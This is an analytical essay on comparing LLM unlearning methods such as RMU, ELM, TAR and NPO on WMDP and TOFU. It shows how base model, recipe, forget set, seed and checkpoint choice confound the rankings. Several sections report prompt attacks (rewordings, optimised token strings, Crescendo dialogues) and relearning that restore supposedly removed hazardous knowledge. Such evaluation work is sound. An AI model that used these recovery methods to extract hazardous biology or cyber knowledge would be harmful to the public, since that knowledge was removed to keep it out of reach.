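The eight LLM-GAT runs share a base model, and so do all the OpenUnlearning runs. Checkpoints from the methods' own developers use different base models. CAIS released RMU on Zephyr-7B, Lapis Labs released TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and Bau Lab released ELM on several models. If RMU looks better than TAR in a collection like this, this may be because knowledge is easier to remove from Zephyr than from Llama.

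In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tested a collection of checkpoints that partly mixes model families. They reworded WMDP's biology questions and measured how much forgotten knowledge each checkpoint then showed. They conclude that the effectiveness of unlearning "does not vary significantly across model families". How well their results support that claim depends on which methods they tested on which base models.

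### Which methods share a base?

The table gives each checkpoint's accuracy on the original biology questions, its highest accuracy under any rewording, and its score on tinyMMLU, a 100-question version of MMLU. All three are percentages. The LLM-GAT checkpoints are the last of the eight saves from each run.

| Base model | Method | Release | Other methods on this base | Biology | Highest after rewording | tinyMMLU |
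|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | RMU | CAIS | ELM | 31 | 34 | 61 |
| Zephyr-7B | ELM | Bau Lab | RMU | 30 | 55 | 62 |
| Mistral-7B | ELM | Bau Lab | none | 29 | 47 | 56 |
| Llama-3-8B | ELM | Bau Lab | none | 34 | 59 | 60 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | ELM | Bau Lab | all seven | 33 | 54 | 57 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | ELM | LLM-GAT | all seven | 33 | 55 | 58 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | RMU | LLM-GAT | all seven | 27 | 30 | 53 |
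| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | PB&J | LLM-GAT | all seven | 32 | 35 | 61 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Representation rerouting | LLM-GAT | all seven | 32 | 33 | 59 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | RMU+LAT | LLM-GAT | all seven | 30 | 32 | 50 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | GradDiff | LLM-GAT | all seven | 27 | 29 | 46 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | RepNoise | LLM-GAT | all seven | 25 | 27 | 37 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | TAR | LLM-GAT | all seven | 27 | 31 | 50 |
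| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | TAR | probably Lapis Labs | all seven | 28 | 31 | 47 |
| Llama-3-8B, version unclear | RMU | not stated | unclear | 28 | 28 | 56 |

All eight methods have checkpoints built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so all 28 pairs of methods share that base model. Only RMU and ELM share a second one, Zephyr-7B. Two of the three model families are also closely related, because Hugging Face made Zephyr-7B by fine-tuning Mistral-7B. Those two share their pretraining and presumably most of their knowledge of biology.

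ELM was the only method that rewording substantially weakened. Its five checkpoints regained between 18 and 25 points, while no other checkpoint gained more than 4. Jang and colleagues credit RMU, PB&J and representation rerouting with effective forgetting and little loss of general knowledge. They suspect that TAR, GradDiff, RepNoise and RMU+LAT resisted rewording partly because the models were damaged more generally. The two groups are not always clearly separated, since RMU scored 53 on tinyMMLU and RMU+LAT scored 50, a difference well within sampling error.

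Their statement about families is therefore based on two methods. The evidence for ELM is fairly good. Bau Lab's and LLM-GAT's versions on Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored within a point of each other in every column, which suggests that the differences between the other ELM rows come mostly from the base model. RMU has one checkpoint on Zephyr and two on Llama models, and the origin of one of those is unknown. The other six methods appear on a single base model, so we can't tell from the results whether they would behave the same way on another.

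### Why the method and the base cannot be separated

A simple statistical model makes the problem precise. Write the score of a checkpoint made with method $m$, base $b$ and recipe $r$ as

$$Y_{mbr}=\mu+\beta_b+\tau_m+\rho_r+(\tau\beta)_{mb}+\varepsilon.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average. The base effect $\beta_b$ is the amount base $b$ adds under every method, and the method effect $\tau_m$ is the amount method $m$ adds on every base. The recipe effect $\rho_r$ covers settings and checkpoint selection. The interaction $(\tau\beta)_{mb}$ is how much better or worse method $m$ does on base $b$ than the separate effects predict, and $\varepsilon$ is noise from the seed and the limited number of test questions.

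Suppose that method A exists only on Llama and method B only on Zephyr. Leaving out the last three terms, which only make matters worse, the available scores are these:

| | Llama | Zephyr |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | $\mu+\beta_L+\tau_A$ | no checkpoint |
| Method B | no checkpoint | $\mu+\beta_Z+\tau_B$ |

The difference between them is

$$Y_{A,L}-Y_{B,Z}=(\tau_A-\tau_B)+(\beta_L-\beta_Z),$$

which is one equation with two unknowns. If A's accuracy on the forget set is 4 points lower than B's, A may be the better method by 4 points. The methods may also be equally good, with Llama the easier base by 4 points, or A may be worse by 4 points and Llama easier by 8. All three explanations fit the data perfectly. More test questions would reduce the noise but could not help to choose between them. A checkpoint of A on Zephyr would help, because A and B could then be compared on the same base.

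In the collection tested by Jang and colleagues, CAIS's RMU model, built on Zephyr, beats the separately released TAR model, built on Llama, by 13 points on tinyMMLU. When both methods start from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in the LLM-GAT release, the gap is only 4 points. Sampling error could explain part of the change, but someone who had only the first pair would probably credit RMU with an advantage that comes largely from the base model or the training recipe.

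### Measuring each checkpoint against its own starting model

The usual repair is to compare each checkpoint with its own starting model. The base effect is in both scores, so it drops out when one is subtracted from the other. Dividing by the starting model's margin above chance then gives the share of the knowledge removed,

$$E=\frac{A(M)-A(M')}{A(M)-0.25},$$

where $A$ is accuracy, $M$ the starting model and $M'$ the checkpoint. This is the unlearning score without its utility term.

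*A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (Pan and Wang, 2026) gives the figures needed to do this for RMU on two base models. The shares in the last column are calculated from the accuracies it reports.

| WMDP questions | Starting model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after RMU | Points lost | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 66.93% | 26.87% | 40.1 | 96% |
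| Biology | Zephyr-7B | 62.84% | 32.05% | 30.8 | 81% |
| Cybersecurity | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 40.66% | 28.23% | 12.4 | 79% |
| Cybersecurity | Zephyr-7B | 44.04% | 31.05% | 13.0 | 68% |

On the biology questions, Llama lost more points than Zephyr and a larger share of the points it started with. On the cybersecurity questions, Zephyr lost slightly more points, but Llama still lost a larger share. Comparing points lost would be the right correction if RMU removed a fixed number of points regardless of how much the model knew, while comparing shares would be right if it removed a fixed fraction. A fixed fraction is more plausible near chance, where few points are left to lose, but two models are too few to test this.

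A small margin above chance also magnifies errors. Llama started less than 16 points above chance on cybersecurity, so a one-point error in the checkpoint's accuracy changes the share removed by more than six percentage points. The same error changes the biology share by about two and a half points.

This repair does not correct for differences in how the models were unlearned. Pan and Wang took the Zephyr RMU model from Li and colleagues and the Llama one from a separate study of human-written jailbreaks. The gap between 96% and 81% may mean that RMU works better on Llama, or that whoever trained the Llama model applied RMU more aggressively.

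### What the repair leaves

Starting models differ in how much they learn, even when researchers train them on the same facts. In the TOFU experiments of *Unlearning What Matters* (2026), the forget-set score before unlearning was 0.58 for Phi-1.5, 0.81 for Llama-2-7B and 0.90 for Qwen-3-8B. A method that lowered all three scores to 0.40 would reduce Phi-1.5's by 0.18 and Qwen-3-8B's by 0.50. Dividing each drop by the starting score puts the drops on one scale, but it ignores which facts each model learned. Qwen-3-8B presumably learned some details about Carmen Montenegro, a fictitious author in TOFU, that Phi-1.5 did not, and those may be harder or easier to remove than the facts both models learned.

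Scores near chance can also hide differences between checkpoints. Pan and Wang ran gradient ascent and NPO on both bases. All four checkpoints scored between 24.7% and 25.0% on biology, so by the formula both methods removed everything from both models. They also scored near chance on MMLU. Pan and Wang then asked each model to reconsider its answers, without telling it whether they were right. The NPO checkpoint on Llama rose to 47.8%, while the one on Zephyr stayed at 25.1%, so the two had tied at first only because neither could score much below chance.

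Chance accuracy can also differ from 25%. A broken model may answer every question with the same letter, and its accuracy is then the share of questions for which that letter is correct. This is probably why Pan and Wang report exactly 26.57% on the cybersecurity questions for both gradient ascent and NPO on Zephyr. Such a model has shown no knowledge of the subject, yet by the formula it kept 8% of Zephyr's margin.

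#### Prompt templates

Instruction-tuned models expect input in a template that differs between families, with special markers around the user's turn and often a system message. A tester comparing Llama with Zephyr can give both models the same plain text, which may suit one better than the other, or use each model's own template, which makes the inputs differ.

Even a small change in the system message can affect the comparison. Pan and Wang used slightly different messages in two experiments, and the RMU checkpoint on Zephyr scored 32.05% with one and 30.95% with the other on the same questions. The share removed rose from 81% to 84% on Zephyr and fell by less than a point on Llama, so the gap between the two base models shrank from 14 points to 11.

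Measuring the starting model with the same template does not always cancel the template's effect. When Pan and Wang put a short dialogue about sociology before each question, Llama's accuracy on biology rose by 3.2 points, but its RMU checkpoint's rose by only 0.8. On Zephyr, the same kind of dialogue lowered the starting model's accuracy by 0.2 points and the checkpoint's by 0.9. The dialogue therefore made RMU look slightly better on both models, by 2.4 points on Llama and 0.7 on Zephyr.

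Unlearning can also stop a model from answering in the format the template asks for. Jang and colleagues found that RMU on Zephyr replied with a bare letter to 37% of the biology questions, compared with 94% for ELM on the same base. RMU's accuracy was 14% when any other reply counted as wrong, and 30% when they compared the probabilities of the four letters instead. A comparison that scored one family the first way and another the second way could show a large difference where none exists.

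### When a method suits one base better than another

An interaction between method and base model is harder to deal with than a base effect, because it can reverse the order of two methods. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) tests five methods on each of two base models, Llama and Zephyr. One method, OrthoGrad, adjusts each unlearning step to interfere as little as possible with the retain set. The shares below are calculated from the paper's biology accuracies, which before unlearning were 69.1% for Llama and 65.9% for Zephyr.

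| Method | Who trained the Llama-3-8B version | Who trained the Zephyr-7B version | Share removed, Llama | Share removed, Zephyr | MMLU points lost, Llama | MMLU points lost, Zephyr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | Diamant and colleagues | CAIS | 100% | 84% | 19.9 | 1.1 |
| SimNPO | Diamant and colleagues | OPTML-Group | 98% | 50% | 22.9 | 11.3 |
| OrthoGrad | Diamant and colleagues | Diamant and colleagues | 95% | 86% | 6.3 | 6.0 |
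| NPO | Diamant and colleagues | OPTML-Group | 90% | 99% | 11.1 | 16.4 |
| ELM | Bau Lab | Bau Lab | 81% | 96% | 6.2 | 5.9 |

RMU removed the most on Llama and ELM the least, but on Zephyr, ELM removed more than RMU. This reversal may come from differences in how aggressively the checkpoints were trained, rather than from a strong interaction between method and base model. RMU lowered Llama's MMLU score by 20 points and Zephyr's by only one. Diamant and colleagues trained the Llama version themselves and apparently applied RMU much more aggressively than CAIS had on Zephyr. The SimNPO and NPO checkpoints also have different makers on the two base models, and their MMLU losses differ between the bases by 12 and 5 points, respectively.

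ELM and OrthoGrad are the better pair for studying the interaction between method and base model, because each method has the same maker and almost the same drop in MMLU on both bases. OrthoGrad removed 13 percentage points more than ELM on Llama but 10 points less on Zephyr. Sampling error could not easily produce this 23-point change. OrthoGrad used a different learning rate on each base, though both rates came from the same search procedure.

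Part of the reversal may still depend on how the models were tested. Jang and colleagues measured Bau Lab's ELM model on Zephyr at 30.2%, while Diamant and colleagues measured it at 26.6%. With the higher figure, ELM would be roughly level with OrthoGrad and RMU on Zephyr but still well behind both on Llama. The gap between methods would therefore still depend on the model family, but the evidence that their order reverses would be weaker.

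How well ELM resists an attack can also depend on the base model. An optimised string of tokens raised its accuracy to 49% on both Zephyr and Llama. Crescendo, a scripted conversation that leads up to the question in stages, raised it to 54% on Zephyr but left it at 25% on Llama. Testing ELM with Crescendo on Llama alone would have missed this weakness.

#### The same variant on four bases

In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) compared RMU with Adaptive RMU, a variant that sets the steering coefficient according to the size of the model's representations. They also tested a new method that learns during training how to balance forgetting and retaining. Their score multiplies a measure of forgetting by a measure of retained MMLU accuracy, both corrected for guessing. Higher scores are better, and a model whose MMLU accuracy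 has fallen to chance scores 0.

| Base model | Untouched | RMU | Adaptive RMU | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Olmo3-7B | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

RMU and Adaptive RMU have similar scores on Llama, Qwen and Olmo, but this is weak evidence of how the methods compare, since neither moved far from the untouched model's score. On Mistral, RMU scored 0.40, a useful improvement, while Adaptive RMU scored 0.00 and destroyed the model's general ability. The new method was the best of the three on Mistral but left Llama unusable.

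An average over the four bases would hide this. RMU averages about 0.32, the new method 0.28 and Adaptive RMU 0.23, but the new method is the best on every base except the one it ruined. The average would therefore mislead someone choosing a method for Qwen or Llama.

The same setting can be moderate for one model and far too strong or too weak for another. Atil and colleagues found that the best balance between forgetting and retaining varied widely between models and datasets. When they used the same learning procedure to reduce toxic language, the retain weight ended at 78 on Mistral and 0.41 on Olmo. Tuning the settings separately for each base model could remove some of the apparent interaction between method and base, although the new method ruined Llama despite tuning its own balance.

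Utility after unlearning also varies with the base model. In *PrivUn* (2026), which tests the removal of private information, most methods left Llama-3.2's accuracy on general questions nearly unchanged, with RMU and DPO the main exceptions, but the losses on GPT-2-Large were severe. The paper suggests that newer architectures may preserve their abilities better. However, the two models were also trained on different amounts of text, so architecture is only one possible reason.

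### What changes inside the model

All these comparisons use the models' answers. TRIAGE, the framework introduced in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, looks for the same kind of interaction in the weights. For a collection of texts $C$, it measures how sensitive the model's loss $\mathcal L$ is to each weight $\theta_i$, and then how much unlearning changes the pattern of sensitivities:

$$\hat F_i(C;\theta)=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x\in C}\left(\frac{\partial\mathcal L(x;\theta)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2,\qquad \Delta(C)=\frac{\|\hat F(C;\theta)-\hat F(C;\theta')\|}{\|\hat F(C;\theta)\|}\times100\%.$$

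Here $\theta$ stands for the starting model's weights and $\theta'$ for the checkpoint's. TRIAGE computes the shift $\Delta$ on the forget texts, on harmless texts from the same field, and on general text from Wikipedia. It then puts each checkpoint in one of four classes:

- **No-op:** every shift is below 1.5%.
- **Globally destructive:** the shift on general text is above 1% and at least three quarters of the larger of the other two.
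- **Partially localized:** the forget texts shift more than the harmless ones from the same field.
- **Collateral dominant:** the harmless texts from the same field shift at least as much as the forget texts.

Ataee and Triantafillou, who developed TRIAGE, ran twelve unlearning methods on four models with WMDP as the task. Each method fell into the same class on both Llama models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B.

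| Method | Both Llama models | Zephyr-7B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | partially localized | collateral dominant | no-op |
| Adaptive RMU | collateral dominant | partially localized | no-op |
| RSV | no-op | partially localized | no-op |
| Obliviate | no-op | collateral dominant | no-op |
| Gradient ascent, GradDiff | globally destructive | globally destructive | collateral dominant |
| LoKU | globally destructive | globally destructive | collateral dominant |
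| NPO, SimNPO, DPO | collateral dominant | collateral dominant | collateral dominant |
| SPUL | globally destructive | globally destructive | globally destructive |
| ATU | no-op | no-op | no-op |

Four of the twelve methods change class between Llama and Zephyr, and five between Llama and Qwen. The paper says in one place that only ATU and SPUL keep a single class, but its tables show that NPO, SimNPO and DPO do too. LoKU's change on Qwen may not be due to the model family, because Ataee and Triantafillou had to leave out a component of the method there.

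Some of the other changes in class reflect smaller differences than the labels imply. RMU is classed differently on Llama-3.1-8B and Zephyr, but on both models it affected the forget texts and the harmless texts almost equally. On Llama-3.1-8B, it shifted the forget texts by 7.1% and the harmless texts by 6.0% (±1.2 points). On Zephyr, the shifts were about 22.1% and 22.6%. The models differed more clearly in the size of the shift, which was about three times as large on Zephyr as on Llama-3.1-8B, and less than 0.1% on Qwen.

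The settings may explain the result on Qwen. Ataee and Triantafillou list one set of settings for each method, with a steering coefficient of 6.5 for RMU. A value that works on Zephyr may be too small for RMU to converge on Qwen3-32B. Qwen is also at least four times as large as the other models, and the only one they loaded with 4-bit weights. Any of these factors could be responsible, so the results are weak evidence about the Qwen family as a whole.

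Two checkpoints in the same class can also behave differently. NPO is collateral dominant on all four models, but it lowered WMDP accuracy by 29% of its starting value on Llama-3.1-8B and did not lower it on Qwen3-32B. None of the other five collateral-dominant checkpoints on Qwen3-32B lowered it either. The class describes where the sensitivities changed, which is a poor guide to whether the model will still answer the WMDP questions.

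### What does agreement across families support?

When a method behaves the same way on several bases, a peculiarity of one base cannot be the cause. The clearest example is ELM, which Jang and colleagues tested on four bases from two separate pretraining lineages. Rewording restored at least 18 points of accuracy on all four. This is good evidence of a weakness in ELM as its developers train it, but the size of the weakness could differ on a new model, since the highest accuracy after rewording ranged from 47% on Mistral to 59% on Llama-3-8B.

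Agreement about the order of two methods needs more bases. If the order were random on each of $k$ independent bases, it would still be the same on all of them with probability

$$2\times\left(\tfrac12\right)^k=2^{1-k}.$$

If two unlearning methods were equally good, the chance that the same one would lead on every base model is one half for two bases and one eighth for four. Zephyr and Mistral should hardly count as two bases here, because they share their pretraining, and the same goes for two closely related Llama models. A large difference that appears on both bases is also harder to dismiss than a small one.

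The scores must also have been able to differ. RMU and Adaptive RMU scored similarly on Qwen and Olmo because neither had much effect, and gradient ascent and NPO scored similarly on Pan and Wang's first test because all the checkpoints scored at chance level. Neither result is evidence that the two methods are equally good.

Relearning results agree across the two models in a more informative way. With the same small amount of training on each model, Ataee and Triantafillou restored 27 points of WMDP accuracy to the RMU checkpoint on Llama-3.1-8B and 28 points to the one on Zephyr, although TRIAGE puts the two checkpoints in different classes. Results for gradient ascent were less consistent: its checkpoint recovered about one point at most on Llama-3.1-8B, but 17 on Zephyr, where the extra training also repaired much of the model's general knowledge. Testing only on Llama would have made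 the damage from gradient ascent look permanent.

The best-supported ranking across families places RMU above ELM at resisting prompt attacks. In the tests by Jang and colleagues and Diamant and colleagues, RMU's highest accuracy under attack was 18 to 25 points below ELM's on both Llama and Zephyr. The RMU models came from three different makers, so a single unusual recipe cannot explain the result. Che and colleagues found the same order on Llama, but with a gap of only four points. Before any attack, RMU removes more than ELM on Llama but the same amount or less on Zephyr.

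## How much of a checkpoint's score comes from its training recipe?

Two RMU checkpoints made from Llama-3-8B-Instruct can differ by more than 40 points on the same test. The best one from Che and colleagues scores 26% on WMDP's biology questions, close to chance. Another public one scores 70.30%, compared with 71.01% for the starting model. Both use the same method and starting model, so the gap must come from the training recipe, in this case mostly from the forget set. Other parts of a recipe usually have smaller effects, but these can still exceed the difference between two methods.

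### Learning rate and loss weights

The learning rate determines how far each training step moves the model's weights, but its effect depends on the loss weights, so the two settings need to be compared together. The file names of LLM-GAT's RMU checkpoints list a learning rate of 0.00005, a retain weight of 90 and a steering coefficient of 20. Scale AI's *Model Card for Llama3-8B-RMU* describes a run on the same starting model with four times the learning rate, about 56 times the retain weight and a steering coefficient of 50. Scale AI chose these settings from a grid of 96 combinations. Yet the two recipes lead to nearly the same biology accuracy. The best LLM-GAT checkpoint scores 26%, and the Scale AI model scores 27% in Pan and Wang's tests.

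A badly chosen loss weight can also give a method a poor reputation. Maini and colleagues weighted forgetting and retaining equally in GradDiff, and later papers often treated it as a weak baseline. *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) tuned the retain weight separately for each method, settling on 2 for GradDiff and 20 for NPO. It then compared the methods on TOFU at roughly equal utility, using a procedure explained below. With 20 authors to forget, GradDiff lowered Llama-2-7B's Extraction Strength on the forget set from 0.83 to 0.10, while NPO lowered it only to 0.37. With 10 authors, NPO did better, reaching 0.11 against GradDiff's 0.34. Tuned GradDiff was therefore competitive with NPO, though not better overall.

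### Layers and low-rank updates

RMU changes only a few layers, which the user has to choose. LLM-GAT and Scale AI both used layers 5 to 7 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For Llama-2-7B on TOFU, Wang and colleagues chose layer 21 and a steering coefficient of 2, and RMU barely worked. With 20 authors to forget, Extraction Strength fell only from 0.83 to 0.75. Dorna and colleagues tried three layers and coefficients up to 100 on a smaller Llama model, and RMU ranked second of eight methods.

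A coefficient of 2 could well be too small at layer 21, which would cause the convergence problem Dang and colleagues found. The two studies also differ in base model and metrics, so the layer may not be the whole explanation.

A run can update all the weights in its chosen layers or train an adapter. The usual kind of adapter is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a weight matrix $W$ and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

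$$W'=W+BA,\qquad B\in\mathbb R^{d\times r},\quad A\in\mathbb R^{r\times k}.$$

$W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, and the rank $r$ is much smaller than either. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096 and $r$ is 16, the run trains about 131,000 parameters instead of 16.8 million.

Training with LoRA instead of updating all the weights can limit the damage from unlearning. *Towards Benign Memory Forgetting for Selective Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) applied IDK Tuning to LLaVA-OneVision, a model that handles images and text. One score on the retain set was 0.57 with LoRA and 0.11 with full updates, and the other retain scores also collapsed with full updates. The comparison may exaggerate the benefit of LoRA if both runs used a learning rate suited to LoRA.

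*LUNE* (2025) introduces a LoRA-based method and also reports better forgetting and utility with it than with full fine-tuning. The method still had higher utility than an older method that was also given LoRA adapters, so something besides the adapter must have helped. The paper points to its choice of modules, its search over ranks and early stopping.

LoRA does not prevent collapse either. *Stable Forgetting* (Garg et al., 2025) notes that GradDiff remains severely unstable with LoRA. The ruined GradDiff checkpoint in Che et al.'s study was also an adapter.

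### The forget set can change which method wins

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, produced the RMU checkpoint that scores 70.30%. They wanted to know whether a language model could write a forget set as good as one assembled by experts, so they unlearned biosecurity with four different sets:

- **Expert:** the biology papers supplied with WMDP.
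- **Textbook:** sentences from 4,000 textbook chapters that GPT-4o-mini wrote for readers from elementary school to PhD level.
- **Filtered:** passages that GPT-4o-mini picked out of two large collections of pretraining text.
- **Keyword:** key facts that GPT-4o-mini listed when given a keyword for the subject.

For each forget set, they searched over the settings of three methods and averaged the three best results. The table gives Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions after unlearning. Its accuracy before unlearning was 71.0%.

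| Forget set | RMU | Representation rerouting | ELM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 27.8% | 29.2% | 56.7% |
| Textbook | 49.2% | 37.7% | 45.0% |
| Filtered | 56.7% | 26.8% | 39.6% |
| Keyword | 71.2% | 67.2% | 51.3% |

RMU lowered accuracy by 43 points with the expert papers and not at all with the keyword list. Its accuracy was 29 points lower than ELM's with the expert papers but 20 points higher with the keyword list. This reversal also appears in the utility score that Zhu and colleagues use, which gives equal weight to forgetting and general ability, so it is not a side effect of damaged models. With the expert papers, that score ranks RMU first, representation rerouting second and ELM third, and the order is reversed with the keyword list.

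The keyword list helped in some cases. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, RMU with this list lowered biology accuracy from 67.5% to 45.7%. For cybersecurity on the same model, the keyword list gave RMU the best balance of forgetting and general ability of all five forget sets tested, including the expert one. The RMU runs were short, with at most 100 steps of four examples each, so a longer run might have made the biology list more effective.

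Unlearning a forget set can harm abilities that seem unrelated to it. For cybersecurity, Zhu and colleagues also tried a forget set of text that TAR's developers had collected from CTFTime, a website about hacking competitions. RMU with this text lowered Llama's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 75% to 2%, compared with 52% when RMU used WMDP's own cybersecurity texts.

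The size of the forget set seems to matter much less than its content. According to *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks* (2025), RMU and NPO unlearn roughly as well with a small random part of the forget set as with all of it, on both WMDP and MUSE. Outside benchmarks, deciding what belongs in the set is difficult. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* gives the example of someone who wants a model to stop reproducing a song but does not know which training documents contain it.

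The retain set affects what knowledge a model keeps after unlearning. Zhu and colleagues used Wikipedia text, which has little to do with university biology. After RMU with the expert papers, Mistral lost only 3 points on MMLU as a whole, but 12 on the college biology questions and 13 on college medicine. Llama lost only 2 points in college biology, so unlearning with a general retain set does not always cause large losses in neighbouring subjects.

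### Stopping point and seed

Stopping training at a different point changes the balance between forgetting and damage, as the TOFU training curves showed. Wang and colleagues measured this effect with KL, a variant of GradDiff whose retain term keeps the model's predictions close to the starting model's. With 10 authors to forget, KL left Llama-2-7B with an Extraction Strength of 0.095 on the forget set, and NPO left it with 0.110. Early stopping lowered KL's result to 0.023 and slightly improved utility, so it changed the score about five times as much as switching between KL and NPO. Early stopping can also reduce forgetting. With two authors, it raised KL's result from 0.05 to 0.10 and returned utility to its original level.

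When a release includes several saves from one run, users choose which to evaluate. On one listing of LLM-GAT's RMU run, the third save had 433 downloads, the eighth had 123, and none of the others had more than 14. Che and colleagues reported the best save of each run, while Jang and colleagues tested the last. Two papers that evaluate "the LLM-GAT RMU model" may therefore use different weights.

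The seed is the part of the recipe that should matter least, since nobody chooses it for its effect. It can still matter a good deal, and there are two seeds to consider: one for the unlearning run and one for training the starting model. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, trained 75 image classifiers for each dataset, changing only the seed, and ran each unlearning method ten times on every classifier. If a study uses $I$ starting models and $J$ unlearning runs on each, the variance of its average score is

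$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar Z)=\frac{1}{I}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{train}}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}}{J}\right),$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{train}}$ is the variance due to the starting model's seed and $\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}$ the variance due to the unlearning seed. Increasing $J$ shrinks only the second term.

When UNSIR, a method that trains the model on disruptive noise, was used to make models forget a whole class of images, the variance in accuracy on that class averaged 38.6 from the starting model and 22.9 from the unlearning seed. With these variances, the average of ten runs on one starting model would have a standard error of 6.4 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for one run on each of ten starting models. Adding more runs on a single starting model could not bring the error below 6.2. The unlearning seed matters more for some methods. It caused most of the variance for Random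 Labels, which trains the model on wrong labels, when the target was only part of a class.

*Unmerge* (2026) repeated its tests on image classifiers with three training seeds. Most of the ranking stayed the same, but two baselines swapped places. One version of the paper's own method scored 0.937, against 0.926 for the rival method SalUn. SalUn's standard deviation across seeds was about 0.036, so three seeds are too few to establish that lead.

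Lanyon and colleagues found the same problem in language models. It affects the OpenUnlearning release, where every unlearned checkpoint comes from the same starting model. A shared starting model makes a comparison fairer only to the extent that that model's quirks affect every method equally. If they favour NPO, they will favour it in every run. This would be quick to check, because training a TOFU starting model of that size took Lanyon and colleagues about ten minutes.

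The order of the starting model's training data matters too. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models on the same four datasets in four different orders. They then had the models unlearn the dataset that had taught them to refuse unsafe requests. On the 1B Llama model, when the safety data came first, NPO lowered the log-probability of a refusal by 1.93 and SimNPO by 1.05. When it came second, NPO lowered it by 0.66 and SimNPO by 1.47. When it came last, neither method lowered it by more than 0.3. Which method worked better therefore depended on the order of the training data, which model cards rarely mention.

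Yu and colleagues call this slow forgetting of recent data the recency effect. It could make TOFU harder than WMDP in one respect, because TOFU's starting models learn about the invented authors in their last stage of training. However, the experiments used only the forget set. Most public checkpoints come from runs that also used a retain term, which may reduce these differences.

### The best run, and by which measure?

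After trying several settings, a developer needs a rule for choosing the run to report. The comparison of eight methods by Dorna and colleagues shows how much depends on that rule and on the final score. They allotted 27 trials to each method. The final score is the harmonic mean of three others:

- **Forgetting** is high when the model does badly on the forget set. It is itself the harmonic mean of $1-m$ over four metrics $m$: Extraction Strength, Truth Ratio, paraphrased probability and exact memorization. The last is the share of an answer's tokens that the model predicts correctly from the tokens before them.
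- **Privacy** measures how closely the model resembles the retain-only model on four membership inference attacks. A perfect match scores 1.
- **Utility** combines TOFU's utility measure with the fluency of the model's answers about the forgotten authors.

An appendix ranks the same checkpoints without privacy.

| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Overall | Overall without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
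| Retain-only model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

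(The appendix prints 0.58 for the retain-only model in both rankings, but the formula without privacy gives 0.47.)

SimNPO ranks first when the overall score includes privacy. Without privacy, it falls to sixth and GradDiff rises from last to first. The cause is over-unlearning, which makes a model worse on the forget set than a model that never saw it. The retain-only model has a forgetting score of only 0.31 because it can guess parts of many answers about Carmen Montenegro, while GradDiff scores 0.97. As on MUSE, this gap makes GradDiff easy to distinguish from the retain-only model, so its privacy score is near zero, and the harmonic mean brings its overall score near zero too.

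Without privacy, the formula rewards over-unlearning. It ranks the retain-only model, the standard for success on TOFU, below six of the eight methods. The ranking with privacy is therefore clearly better for requests to delete personal data. When the goal is to remove dangerous knowledge, over-unlearning may be harmless as long as the model keeps its other abilities, so GradDiff's low privacy score would matter less than its loss of utility.

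The selection rule contributed to the reversal. Dorna and colleagues chose each method's checkpoint by the harmonic mean of forgetting and utility. They left out privacy because measuring it requires a retain-only model, which a developer would not normally have. The rule therefore favoured checkpoints that had forgotten too much, which the final score then penalised. GradDiff's grid may have included a milder checkpoint that would have ranked much higher.

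The same rule chose a SimNPO checkpoint that forgot almost exactly as much as the retain-only model. SimNPO's grid evidently had no checkpoint that forgot much more and kept high utility, because one with a forgetting score of 0.5 and a utility of 0.9, for example, would have scored 0.64 and been chosen over the one that scored 0.49. SimNPO's first place may therefore be partly due to the range of settings that Dorna and colleagues happened to search. They published the checkpoints and the retain-only model, so anyone can apply a different rule, such as choosing the checkpoint whose forgetting score is closest to 0.31.

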